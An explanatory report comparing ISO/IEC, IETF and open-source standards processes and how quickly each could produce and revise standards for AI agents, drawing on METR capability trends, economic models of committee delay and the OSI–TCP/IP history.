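# Which standards-making processes can keep pace with AI agents

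## How standards are made and what keeping pace means

A technical standard is a published document that many parties agree to follow when they build, test or run something. Standards specify the shape of plugs, the strength of crash helmets and the way a web server sends a page to a browser. Most are voluntary, but laws and contracts often make them mandatory. Many come from formal consensus bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations comment on successive drafts and vote on them. Others come from groups that base their standards on working software, including browser makers, open-source projects and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols. A specification can also become a de facto standard by spreading through use, without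 any formal body's approval.

AI agents are a new subject for all of these organisations. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, running code or acting on websites with little human input. Companies release better agents every few months, while a standard may take years to write. A standard for agents can therefore be out of date when it is published, or appear after people have settled on another practice. The risk of this depends largely on the procedure used to write the standard.

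The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), a blog post by one of the engineers who started its discussions on agents, describes someone who asks a chatbot for good restaurants in Shenzhen, narrows down the list and has it book a table. To book, the chatbot has to deal with a booking company's agent, so the two need a common message format for naming the service, passing on the date and number of guests, and returning a result or an error. Agents also need a common format to call ordinary software tools, such as a calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides one. A document that specifies such a format is an interoperability standard, because it lets systems from different makers work together.

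If the restaurant wants a deposit, the user will need to confirm the payment, according to the post. A rule on when an agent must ask a person belongs in a safety standard, which covers what a system or its operator must do to keep harm low, or how to test this. Such a rule is harder to get right than a message format. If two agents use different formats, the booking fails at once and both companies have a reason to fix it. But an agent that pays without asking causes no visible problem until it pays for the wrong thing, and then the customer bears the cost. Asking too often also does harm, because it can lead to what the post calls "prompt fatigue", where people approve requests without reading them.

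### From proposal to International Standard at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC each have one member per country, called the national body. Since 5 October 2026 they have worked from a single rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which divides a project into the stages below. P-members are the national bodies that have signed up to participate actively in the relevant committee. Experts from the member countries write the text, and companies have no vote of their own.

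| Stage | Text | Procedure and time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Outline or early draft | The committee studies the subject. The item lapses after 24 months without a formal proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Ballot of 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve, and at least four (five in a large committee) must supply experts |
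| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts write until they agree. No fixed length |
| Committee | Committee draft | Comment rounds of 8 to 16 weeks each, until the chair judges that there is consensus. The chair may skip this stage |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Vote of 12 weeks by all national bodies. It passes with two-thirds of the P-members' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
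| Approval | Final draft | Vote of 6 weeks with the same majorities and no further technical changes. Unnecessary if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical change |
| Publication | International Standard | Central office corrects errors and publishes within 6 weeks |

The clock starts when the members approve the proposal, according to an older ISO planning chart for committees. A project is dropped automatically if it has not reached the enquiry stage after 30 months or the approval stage after 36. The committee may ask once for up to 12 extra months. Until October 2026, committees instead chose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months at the outset. ISO (2026) announced in a letter of 1 May that the single limit would replace these tracks. The longest track was in regular use until then. For example, ISO (2026) assigned it to two projects on biometric image quality in a February list of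 new work items. Committees can still set earlier dates, and the rules instruct them to aim for the shortest possible development time.

Voting takes up little of the three years. One round of comments, one enquiry vote and one final vote take 26 weeks in total. Even if the committee's secretariat uses all the time it has for compiling comments and preparing the next text, getting from the first committee draft to the approval stage takes about 56 weeks, or 13 months. The other 23 months are for writing the working draft and for further rounds when members disagree.

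Disagreement is slow to settle because ISO/IEC define consensus as broad agreement among members, with no significant group among those affected still objecting on a point of substance. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, though if they fail they may record it and carry on. The committee must also respond to every comment, and an objector can appeal. The rules allow an idea to spend up to 24 months as a preliminary item, three in the proposal ballot, 48 in development and nearly six in final voting and publication, a total of more than six and a half years. If companies are likely to have adopted another solution by the time a project finishes, the committee must cancel the project or turn it into a different kind of document.

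ISO and IEC have two lighter types of document for subjects that are still changing. A Technical Specification suits a subject "still under development". It can go straight from a working draft to an eight-week ballot that requires a two-thirds majority. A Publicly Available Specification is for an urgent market need, and requires only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. It may be a text that an outside organisation has already published, in which case the committee's chair can open the ballot directly. It lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse. An ISO committee could therefore publish a specification from an open-source project within a few months, if most of its members agreed.

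Traditionally, a published standard has had a systematic review at least every five years. According to the ISO letter, stability dates will replace this rule on 1 May 2027. The committee will name a year until which users can expect the text to stay unchanged. That year can be at most five years away for a first edition, and at most 12 years away each time the committee later confirms the text. A committee may still reopen a standard at any time, and may begin a revision while the current text is at the enquiry stage. It may not issue an update as a correction, because ISO/IEC allow corrections only for errors and ambiguities, not for outdated information. A revision counts as a new project and goes through drafting, comments and votes again. For texts that need frequent changes, there are special arrangements, such as a maintenance agency with delegated authority or a standard in the form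 of a database.

### From individual draft to Internet Standard at the IETF

People take part in the IETF as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists, although employers usually pay for their time. The IETF has no national delegations or paid membership. A proposal begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can post on the IETF's site. It has no official standing and expires after six months unless its author posts a new version.

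If a draft fits an existing working group, its author takes it there. A new subject usually needs a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF, at which the IETF tests whether the topic merits a working group. The topic of agents went through this step in 2026. Jonathan Rosenberg and a colleague, who wrote the IETF blog post, had first held an informal side meeting at the IETF's gathering in Montreal in November 2025, with 125 people in the room and about as many online. Krishnan then filed the formal request for a two-hour BoF, *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), which the IETF's leadership had approved by June. Its proponents included engineers from Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei and China Mobile. The request form has questions about existing protocols and about open-source projects that implement the work. Krishnan listed MCP, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), by which agents exchange tasks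 and results, and a framework named AGNTCY. He proposed that any changes to existing IETF protocols should go to the working groups already responsible for them, so that the new group would not have to write everything itself.

An IETF working group forms when the Internet Engineering Steering Group, a committee of senior IETF participants, approves its charter, which sets its scope and deliverables. The group then adopts one or more drafts and edits them. It decides by rough consensus, which means participants must answer objections but need not all agree. The chairs judge when the group has reached consensus, without relying on a vote to decide. Working implementations, or "running code", count as evidence that people can build a specification and that it is useful. The IETF's best-known phrase, "rough consensus and running code", dates from the early 1990s, when the internet's protocols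 were competing with a set from ISO.

When the group thinks a draft is finished, the chairs usually issue a last call within the group. A member of the steering group then reviews the text and opens a second last call to the whole IETF for at least two weeks. Next, the steering group holds a ballot. Any one member can raise a point for discussion, which holds up the document until the authors have dealt with it. After approval, editors publish the text as a numbered RFC with the status of Proposed Standard.

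The only level above Proposed Standard is Internet Standard, which requires at least two independent implementations that work together, widespread deployment and successful experience in operation. A Proposed Standard does not formally require an implementation, though a working group will find it harder to win support without one. Many protocols that carry a large part of the world's traffic have stayed at Proposed Standard for years, and few people mind. An RFC never changes after publication, so revising one means publishing a new RFC that updates or replaces it.

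The IETF has no equivalent of ISO's 36-month limit. Working groups set milestones and often miss them. The agent work had already taken about seven months to get from a side meeting to an approved BoF request, before any working group could begin drafting. The IETF can be faster in practice because its drafts are public from the first day and programmers can build from them while debate continues.

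### Living standards and open-source foundations

Editors update a living standard continuously instead of publishing editions, and the version on the website is always the current one. The best-known example is the HTML standard, which programmers use to build web browsers. If an engineer finds that a paragraph does not match what browsers do, an editor can fix it within days, without starting a new project or holding a vote among countries. The drawback is that a contract or law that refers to a living standard has to name a dated snapshot, or its obligations may change without the agreement of the parties or lawmakers.

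Open-source foundations, such as the Linux Foundation, are non-profits that act as neutral hosts for shared software. Typically the foundation holds the project's name and other legal assets and collects fees from member companies, while the project's maintainers decide on the technical content. The specification often sits in the same public repository as code that implements it. Anyone can propose changes to either, and the maintainers decide which to accept and when to issue a numbered release. Several of the agent protocols on Krishnan's list are developed in such projects, and he wants the IETF to supply building blocks that they can adopt. A foundation's procedures can be as quick as its maintainers like, but how the maintainers treat outsiders depends on how they got their position and who employs them.

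### Three delays and the age of a rule

A process keeps pace with agents if three delays stay short relative to how fast agents change: the time to produce a first usable version, the time to revise it, and the time until most systems follow it.

The date of formal approval is a poor guide to when a standard becomes usable, how quickly it can be revised or how soon it is adopted. A usable version may exist long before approval, as a public draft, or may come later if the approved text is too vague to build from. The speed of revision depends on who is allowed to reopen the text and how much of the original procedure they have to repeat. The time to adoption varies most. A new message format can reach thousands of products in a routine software update, while a rule that an operator must train staff, keep records and hire an auditor spreads slowly unless the law gives operators a reason to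 hurry. In the European Union, for example, companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law.

One figure can combine the delays. Suppose the drafters form their picture of the technology on the day they begin. Call the drafting time *D*, the adoption time *U* and the interval between revisions *R*, all in months. By the time most systems follow the rule, that picture is *D* + *U* months old. The rule stays in force until its successor has spread equally far, *R* months later, when the picture is *D* + *U* + *R* months old. The age rises steadily from the lower figure to the higher, so the average lies halfway:

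average age of the rule in force = *D* + *U* + *R*/2

A formal standard that takes 36 months to write and 12 to spread, with a new edition every 60, has an average age of 36 + 12 + 60/2 = 78 months, or six and a half years. A specification that an open-source project writes in three months, that spreads in one and that the maintainers revise every three has an average age of 3 + 1 + 3/2 = 5.5 months. Both cases are illustrations. The 36 and the 60 come from ISO's limits, while the 12 and all the open-source figures are assumptions.

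The formula slightly overstates the age of committee standards, because drafters keep learning while they write, and an ISO text remains open to technical changes until the enquiry stage ends. It can also understate the age. If a committee waits for the five-year review before deciding on a revision, and the revision takes another 36 months, the interval between editions and the average age are both 96 months. The formula also leaves out the time before a first edition takes hold, when there is no rule at all.

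Faster drafting has a limited effect. If a committee wrote its standard overnight, but took 12 months to get it adopted and then didn't revise it for five years, the rule's average age over those five years would still be 42 months.

### How fast agents change

Whether 78 months is long depends on how fast AI agents improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the most widely cited measure of agents' progress and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they need. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example,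 an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent usually finishes much sooner, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can run unattended.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest measurements, published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's earlier plot, and that some capabilities have stayed on an exponential path since. At the four-month rate, task length doubles 19.5 times over the slow rule's average age of 78 months, and about 1.4 times over the fast rule's average age of 5.5 months.

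*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis behind the four months, allowing for uncertainty about how long people really take. One plausible kind of systematic error would shift the horizons of individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is all this calculation needs, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The paper could not rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

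A more serious doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, a doubling time of four months is too short for real work. The table therefore includes a deliberately slow doubling time of 12 months.

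| | Five-year revisions, 36 months of drafting | Five-year revisions, instant drafting | Open-source case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of the rule | 78 months | 42 months | 5.5 months |
| Doublings, at 4 months each | 19.5 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Growth in task length | about 740,000-fold | about 1,400-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Doublings, at 12 months each | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth in task length | about 90-fold | about 11-fold | 1.4-fold |

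The 740,000 figure should not be read as a forecast, because it would turn a one-hour task into one of several hundred working years, far outside anything METR has measured. Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The ratio between the processes is more reliable, because the slow rule is 14 times as old as the fast one whatever the doubling time. Even at 12 months per doubling, the slow rule describes agents that could manage only about a ninetieth of the task length of those it governs.

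All of this concerns one dimension of what agents can do, mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Progress on judgment has been weaker. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Task length is also an imperfect proxy for danger, because the damage an agent can do also depends on whether it has, say, the password to a bank account or is confined to a locked-down test machine.

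Some rules go out of date faster than others, and tests go out of date quickly. The first version of METR's tests dates from March 2025, and a larger set of tasks later replaced it. By May 2026 METR had to add a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks were no longer hard enough. A safety standard that required either set would have needed a new edition within about a year. The rule that an agent must ask before it spends its user's money can stay useful for longer, because it makes sense for both a two-minute task and a two-week one. Its details may still need to change. An agent that makes one purchase per errand can ask each time, but one that makes three hundred in an afternoon would either send its user too many requests or need a spending limit, which somebody would have to write into the standard.

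## Why committees are slow: economic models and measured delays

Much of an ISO project's time can be spent on disagreement, even when every participant wants a standard. Economists explain this by the companies' mixed motives. They all gain if their products work together, but each would prefer its own design to be the common one. If its design is chosen, a company that has already built a product around it avoids the cost of rebuilding, and may collect royalties or reach the market first. Each company therefore has a reason to hold out for a while in case its rivals give way.

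### Committee, market or both

In *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, Farrell and Saloner (1988) compared three ways for firms to arrive at the same design. In a committee, firms negotiate before any of them makes an irrevocable choice. In a market, one firm commits to its design without negotiating and hopes the others will follow. In a mix of the two, firms negotiate but may also commit on their own. They found that a committee is slower than a market but more likely to produce a common standard. They also found that the committee does better overall, even after accounting for the delay, and that the mix improves on the committee.

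*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011), a survey of this field, describes the committee as a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever is willing to wait longer. It compares the market to a game in which two players can grab the same dollar. A player who grabs alone wins it, but both lose if they grab together, as when two firms launch incompatible products at the same time.

A small example with invented numbers shows why these results hold. Two firms have designs of equal quality. A firm gets 10 if both adopt its own design, 6 if both adopt the rival's, and 4 if they go ahead with incompatible ones. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.9, which economists call a discount factor.

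In the committee, each firm either concedes or holds in every round. If only one concedes, the other's design becomes the standard. If both concede, they toss a coin, which is worth 8 to each on average. If both hold, they meet again. Neither firm can afford to be predictable, because a rival who knew that it was about to concede would simply hold. In the balanced solution, each therefore concedes with a probability *p* that leaves the other indifferent between conceding and holding:

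8*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*

The left side is the payoff from conceding, and the right side is the payoff from holding. *V* is the value of the game at the start of a round. Since both choices are worth the same, *V* equals the left side, 6 + 2*p*. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.145. Talks continue only if both firms hold, which has a probability of 0.855² ≈ 0.73, so agreement takes 3.7 rounds on average. Each firm's expected payoff is 6.29.

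In the market, each firm either commits to its own design or waits. The same kind of calculation gives a 71% probability that a firm commits in each round. The process ends almost at once, but more than half the time both firms commit in the same round and end up with incompatible designs. The expected payoff is 5.76.

The committee's advantage doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A firm in a committee can always get at least 6 by conceding. A firm that waits in the market gets 6 if its rival commits and otherwise loses time, so waiting is worth less than 6 on average. Committing can't be worth more than waiting, because then no firm would wait.

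For the mix, suppose that meetings alternate with rounds in which either firm may commit.

| | Average number of rounds | Chance of a common standard | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.1 | 45% | 5.76 |
| Committee | 3.7 | 100% | 6.29 |
| Alternating meetings and market rounds | 1.7 | 72% | 6.49 |
| Coin toss at the first meeting | 1 | 100% | 8.00 |

The mix does better than the committee because holding out is riskier. If a meeting fails, the next round may leave both firms with incompatible products, so each concedes with a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.145. The advantage would disappear if the firms could commit on the same day that a meeting failed, because the failure would then cause no delay. They would hold out more, and the expected payoff would drop to 6.14, slightly below the committee's.

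Farrell and Simcoe see a similar logic in the IETF's "rough consensus and running code". Companies can experiment with code before the group settles every issue, but they still need broad agreement before they implement a protocol widely.

### Higher stakes, longer waits

Now let the loser get 2 instead of 6, perhaps because it would have to throw away a finished product. The indifference equation becomes

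6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 10*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)*V*, with *V* = 2 + 4*p*

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.026, and agreement takes 19.5 rounds on average. The wait is five times as long, although the winner's prize is the same. Each firm's expected payoff is 2.10, compared with 6 from an immediate coin toss, so nearly two-thirds of the standard's value is lost to delay.

More frequent meetings would hardly help. If the committee met twice as often, each round would be half as long (a discount factor of about 0.95), but firms would be about half as likely to concede at each meeting. The wait, measured in the original rounds, would fall from 3.7 to 3.4 in the milder case and from 19.5 to 19.2 in the harsher one. Shorter ballots therefore save very little time when members are waiting for each other to concede, although they do help when the committee is waiting for paperwork.

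### When waiting selects the better design

In the example, a coin toss beats every other procedure because the designs are equally good. Real designs differ, and each firm usually knows more about its own. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009; final version 2012) adds this private knowledge to the war of attrition. In its model, the winner gets *W* times the quality of the winning design and the loser gets *L* times that quality, so both payoffs rise with quality. A firm with a good design expects more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the better design wins.

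The length of the wait depends on what the 2009 paper calls vested interest, *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. With payoffs of 10 and 6 it is about 0.67, and with 10 and 2 it is 4. Suppose a design's quality *q* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The paper's general solution then implies that a firm concedes at time

*t*(*q*) = −(*v*/*r*) ln(1 − *q*²)

where *r* is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a payoff. A firm with a middling design (*q* = 0.5) gives up after 0.29*v*/*r*, and one with an excellent design (*q* = 0.9) after 1.66*v*/*r*. If vested interest is six times as high, every wait is six times as long.

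Whether the better design is worth the wait also depends on *v*. A coin toss gives an average quality of 0.50, and a referee who could see the quality of both designs would achieve 0.67. After a deduction for delay, the waiting game is worth 0.57 when the payoffs are in the ratio 10 to 6, which is better than the coin toss, but only 0.37 when the ratio is 10 to 2, which is worse. The worst cases occur when both designs are good, because both firms wait a long time to settle a small difference in quality.

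Firms can't easily end the contest by paying competitors to concede. Farrell and Simcoe point out that such payments could cause trouble under antitrust law and might tempt companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. They suggest two other remedies. One is to adopt patent-licensing rules that narrow the gap between winning and losing, which reduces the wait and still lets the better design win. The other is to have a neutral party let the contest run for some time, then pick a design at random if nobody has conceded. This party could be a government agency with a deadline, a neutral member with a casting vote, or a very large customer. With a well-chosen deadline, this can work better than either endless waiting or an immediate coin toss, although a firm that knows its design is good has reason to oppose it.

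Farrell and Simcoe note that a deadline that only ends the project is weaker, because the firms can start again. ISO automatically cancels projects that overrun, and this rule may have the same weakness if members who still want the standard propose it again.

The model selects better designs because it assumes that only a better design makes a firm wait longer. That assumption may often fail, since a large firm with other income may wait longer than a small competitor that needs a standard before its money runs out. The contest would then select the richer firm's design.

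These models also treat delay as pure waste, apart from what it reveals about quality. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the American Economic Review in 2012) models a committee whose proposals can improve over time. In each period, every member may find a better version of its design, and the member with the best one offers it to the committee along with concessions such as a cheaper licence. A sensible committee stops when further improvement is no longer worth the delay. Members continue past that point only if they care whose design wins and if, in addition, the giver loses more from a concession than the receiver gains.

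These models all assume that proposals already exist and that their owners know what they would gain. That assumption fits two companies with rival message formats better than a new safety problem, where nobody may yet know what a good rule would be. The models also leave out the users whom the standard will affect.

### Commercial stakes and delay at the IETF, 1993–2003

Simcoe could test the theory on the IETF because its participants became more commercial while its procedure stayed much the same. Its early members came mainly from universities and government, and until 1991 the main American research network prohibited commercial use. People from private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and more than 80% in 2001. Some of these companies brought their commercial rivalries into the IETF. Microsoft and AOL submitted competing proposals to a group on instant messaging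 while they were fighting over that market, and Cisco clashed with two start-ups over wireless access points.

The study follows 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups from 1993 to 2003 and revised at least once. Simcoe measured delay as the number of days from a draft's first submission to its last revision. He gauged commercial stakes by what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a group's mailing list with addresses ending in .com or .net in the year before the draft arrived.

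A simple comparison of groups would be misleading, because companies may be drawn to technically difficult subjects that would take long anyway. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the IETF also publishes. These go through the same chairs, reviews and editors, often in the same working group, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. If a larger share of companies slows the standards but not the other documents, difficult technology or a slow chair is unlikely to be the cause.

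For each additional percentage point of company participation, the difference in delay between standards and other documents grew by 7.8 days. Company participation rose by about 30 percentage points over the period, so Simcoe concluded that commercialisation had added about eight months to a typical standard.

The eight-month figure combines two changes. In the same calculation, each additional point of company participation was associated with 4.5 more days for standards and 3.3 fewer days for the other documents. Eight months is therefore the right estimate only if we assume that standards would also have become faster if nobody had fought over them. Without that assumption, the increase over 30 points is about four and a half months. When Simcoe analysed standards alone, he got a similar 4.2 days per point. Comparing documents within the same working group gave a difference of 5.4 days.

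Another problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Authors sometimes move a contested proposal off the standards track, which makes the comparison documents look slower than they should. One proposal for looking up names on local networks went through 48 revisions as a would-be standard before the IETF published it as informational. To correct for this, Simcoe inferred each author's original intention from the wording of the first draft, since standards use capitalised terms such as "MUST" for their requirements. The estimate rose to 12.3 days per point, or about a year over the whole period, but with a wide margin of error. In every version of the analysis, commercial participation slows standards, and in most the total delay is between four and eight months.

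Commercial conflict was not the only cause of the slowdown. Standards submitted in 1993 took an average of 490 days, and those submitted in 2001 took 1,002 days. Over the full period, delays grew by 49 days a year for standards. They also grew by 31 days a year, more than half as much, for documents that carried no endorsement, which companies had little reason to block.

The effect was strongest where companies were building new products, in applications and the transport protocols just below them, and weak or absent for the routing protocols lower down. Protocols for AI agents belong among the applications. Standards with an author from a university or non-profit also had about five months of extra delay relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they can't offer a rival a patent licence or support for its proposal in another group.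 This result is less secure than the main one, because it shrank to three months and lost statistical significance in the comparison within working groups. But if it is right, researchers who propose safety rules may wait longer than companies would.

The study doesn't show whether the extra months were wasted. Earlier drafts reported that standards that took longer also attracted more citations. Simcoe noted that long arguments might produce better standards, or people might just argue longer about important ones.

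### Where the time goes

For *RFC Evaluation 2018*, Huitema (2021) picked 20 of that year's RFCs at random, traced each from first draft to publication, and asked its authors what had delayed it. Three came from outside the normal IETF process. The other 17 took 1,200 days on average, or three years and four months. They spent 999 of those days with authors and working groups, 110 in IETF-wide review and 104 with the editors. Halving the time spent on IETF-wide review and editing would save less than four months.

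For comparison, Huitema drew 20 RFCs each from 1998 and 2008.

| Year of publication | Fastest quarter took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 169 days | 365 days | 442 days |
| 2008 | 869 days | 1,081 days | 1,675 days |
| 2018 | 715 days | 1,221 days | 1,537 days |

Huitema warns that the samples are too small for precise estimates, so the difference between 2008 and 2018 means little. The threefold rise after 1998 is much harder to attribute to chance. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails, also found that standards were taking longer to produce. It found that protocols had become more complex too, which may help explain why even uncontested documents slowed down. The IETF also had fewer people for each RFC, with 8.0 participants at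 an average meeting for every RFC published in 1998 and 5.1 in 2018.

The histories of individual RFCs include several kinds of delay that a single average hides:

- **Testing.** Version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, took 1,576 days. Participants built and tested several implementations, researchers checked the design with formal proofs, and trial deployments turned up problems when the text was almost finished.
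- **Deadlock.** A proposal for password-based encryption in TLS failed to win consensus in its working group. Its author eventually published it outside the IETF process, six and a half years after the first draft.
- **Finding a home.** The authors of an extension to TLS took it to two working groups before the IETF's leaders decided that it needed a new one. It took more than three years, and some of the companies that had planned to use it lost interest.
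- **Neglect.** An RFC that told makers of a login system to stop using two outdated ciphers waited about nine months between IETF-wide review and approval. The steering group still had to decide how to classify an older document, and for some time nobody pushed for an answer.

The war-of-attrition model describes the deadlock well, but it does not cover the neglected document, which was more like a safety rule than the other documents were. Few people gained from its publication, so few pushed for it.

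Comparable figures for the formal bodies are older. Farrell and Simcoe quote annual reports in which the IEC gave an average development time of 87 months in 1991 and stated in 1999 that a fifth of its standards had taken less than three years. The present limit of 36 months to the approval stage is therefore strict by historical standards, but it does not show how long committees actually take.

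The IETF is not obviously faster than that limit. The 2018 sample measures IETF time from the first draft by any individual, while ISO measures from when members approve a project. Adoption by a working group is a closer equivalent to ISO's starting point, and measured from there, the 17 RFCs still took about 31 months on average. These publication dates do not show the IETF to be several times faster than ISO.

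The publication date of a standard can be a poor guide to when people start using it. CUBIC, a method for controlling how fast computers send data over a network, dates from 2005. Linux adopted it soon afterwards and other major operating systems followed, but the RFC that describes it came out only in 2018. The document was reportedly not a high priority because everybody already had the method. Measured by publication date, CUBIC took 13 years, although it was in wide use for most of that time. Practice can also lag behind publication, as when outdated ciphers disappeared from products only very slowly after the RFC against them came out.

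Citation counts don't reliably measure how widely a standard is used. Huitema found only one citation for an RFC that both Firefox and Chrome had implemented, while the most cited RFC in his 2008 sample defined security extensions for an experimental protocol that carried little internet traffic. A long development time therefore doesn't show whether a standard is good or how widely it is used.

### What this means for agent standards

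Commercial conflict can slow a standards body even when it insists on running code. The IETF had public drafts, working implementations and no national delegations throughout the period that Simcoe studied, yet commercial conflict added months to its standards. Running code can show that a design works, but when two rival designs both work, it doesn't settle which company should have to rebuild its product.

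An eight-month dispute matters more for a fast process than for a slow one. It would raise the average age of the slow rule in the earlier comparison from 78 months to 86, and the average age of the open-source specification from 5.5 months to 13.5. At METR's four-month doubling time, the length of task agents can complete would double twice during the dispute.

Farrell and Simcoe list several ways to reduce such fights, each with a drawback. A group can start before companies have products to defend, but then companies have little reason to contribute their technology. It can standardise the parts on which members agree and leave the rest optional, but this sacrifices full compatibility. Rivals can go to separate organisations, which works if converting between the resulting standards is cheap. But it can lead to a bigger fight, as when the Blu-ray and HD-DVD camps each founded a forum for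 their own video disc.

These models exclude firms that would prefer to have no standard, which is a problem when applying them to safety. Farrell and Simcoe's waiting game assumes that every firm prefers either proposal to no standard, so someone eventually concedes. That assumption is plausible for message formats, but a company may well be better off without a safety rule if others bear the harm.

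Suppose a firm in the first version of the game earns 0.7 in every round in which no rule exists. If it never agrees to a rule, it collects 0.7/(1 − 0.9) = 7 in total, more than the 6 it would get under its rival's rule. It will therefore hold out for its own rule indefinitely, and if its rival is in the same position, they will never agree. A tie-breaker with the power to impose a rule would end the deadlock, and so would a law or a large customer that made it expensive to operate without one. Better technical evidence would end it only if it changed what the firms stood to gain.

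## OSI and TCP/IP: what the best-known case shows

The best-known contest between a formal standards body and a group of implementers was over how computers should exchange data. From 1977, ISO worked on a complete set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol (TCP/IP). Most governments and large computer companies backed OSI, but by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won, and the internet still runs on it. The history gives some support to the lesson engineers often draw from it, that working software beats committees, but half a dozen other explanations fit it too.

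### From a rejected proposal to a government mandate

The two sides started out together. In 1972, researchers from the United States, Britain and France formed a group to promote a standard for packet switching, in which computers split a message into blocks and send each one separately. The researchers wanted datagrams, which are packets that travel independently without a connection. IBM and Europe's state telephone monopolies wanted virtual circuits, which set up a connection before any data flows, as a phone call does (Andrew Russell, *OSI*, IEEE Spectrum, 2013). Virtual circuits kept control inside the network, with the telephone companies, while datagrams moved it to the computers at the network's edges (Russell, *Open Systems and the Limits of Democratic Design, 1970s–1980s*, 2014).

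In 1975 the group submitted a datagram protocol to the CCITT, the international body for telephone standards. The telecom engineers there rejected it as too risky and untested, and a year later published their own standard, X.25, based on virtual circuits. Vint Cerf, the group's chair, resigned and joined ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He and Robert Kahn directed the development of TCP/IP there, with a small community of contractors. Many of the group's other members took their ideas to ISO.

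ISO's work began in 1977 with a British proposal for standards that would let computers from any maker work together. This was partly a commercial strategy to open up markets that IBM and the telephone monopolies dominated. Charles Bachman, an American database expert, chaired the committee and divided the problem into seven layers, from cables (layer 1) through data transport (layer 4) to applications such as email (layer 7). Separate groups could then work on separate layers. The model became an International Standard in 1984, and standards for transport, email, directories and network management followed.

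By then OSI had support from the European Economic Community, from governments on three continents and from companies including IBM, Honeywell and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Even the US government, which was paying for TCP/IP, came to support OSI. In 1985 the National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Department of Commerce required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990.

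### The switch of January 1983

TCP/IP was already in daily use by the time of these decisions. ARPA's network, the ARPANET, had run on an older protocol, NCP. In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) gave the organisations on the network until 1 January 1983 to replace NCP with TCP/IP on all their computers. During the change, a few machines that ran both protocols would relay traffic between those that ran only one.

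Postel estimated the load on these relays by multiplying the number of hosts that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP/IP. If the 200 hosts had split evenly, the figure would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. He expected most of them to run both protocols for a while, which would keep the peak at 85 × 45 = 3,825. He called the calculation speculative, but it shows that a gradual change was manageable because a host that ran both protocols needed no relay.

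ARPA could also force sites to give up NCP. When someone claimed that nobody could, Postel pointed to a simple change in the software of the ARPANET's switches, in a notice reproduced in Living Internet's *TCP/IP Internet Protocol*. According to BTW Media, the switches did later reject NCP traffic, although administrators could request temporary exceptions, which were listed publicly with expiry dates. *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (Bärwolff, 2009) reads the plan and progress reports as evidence that the transition ran from early 1982 to mid-1983. Replacing the protocol on about 250 hosts therefore took roughly a year and a half, even though a single sponsor paid for the network and could cut off sites that refused.

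### The revolt of 1992

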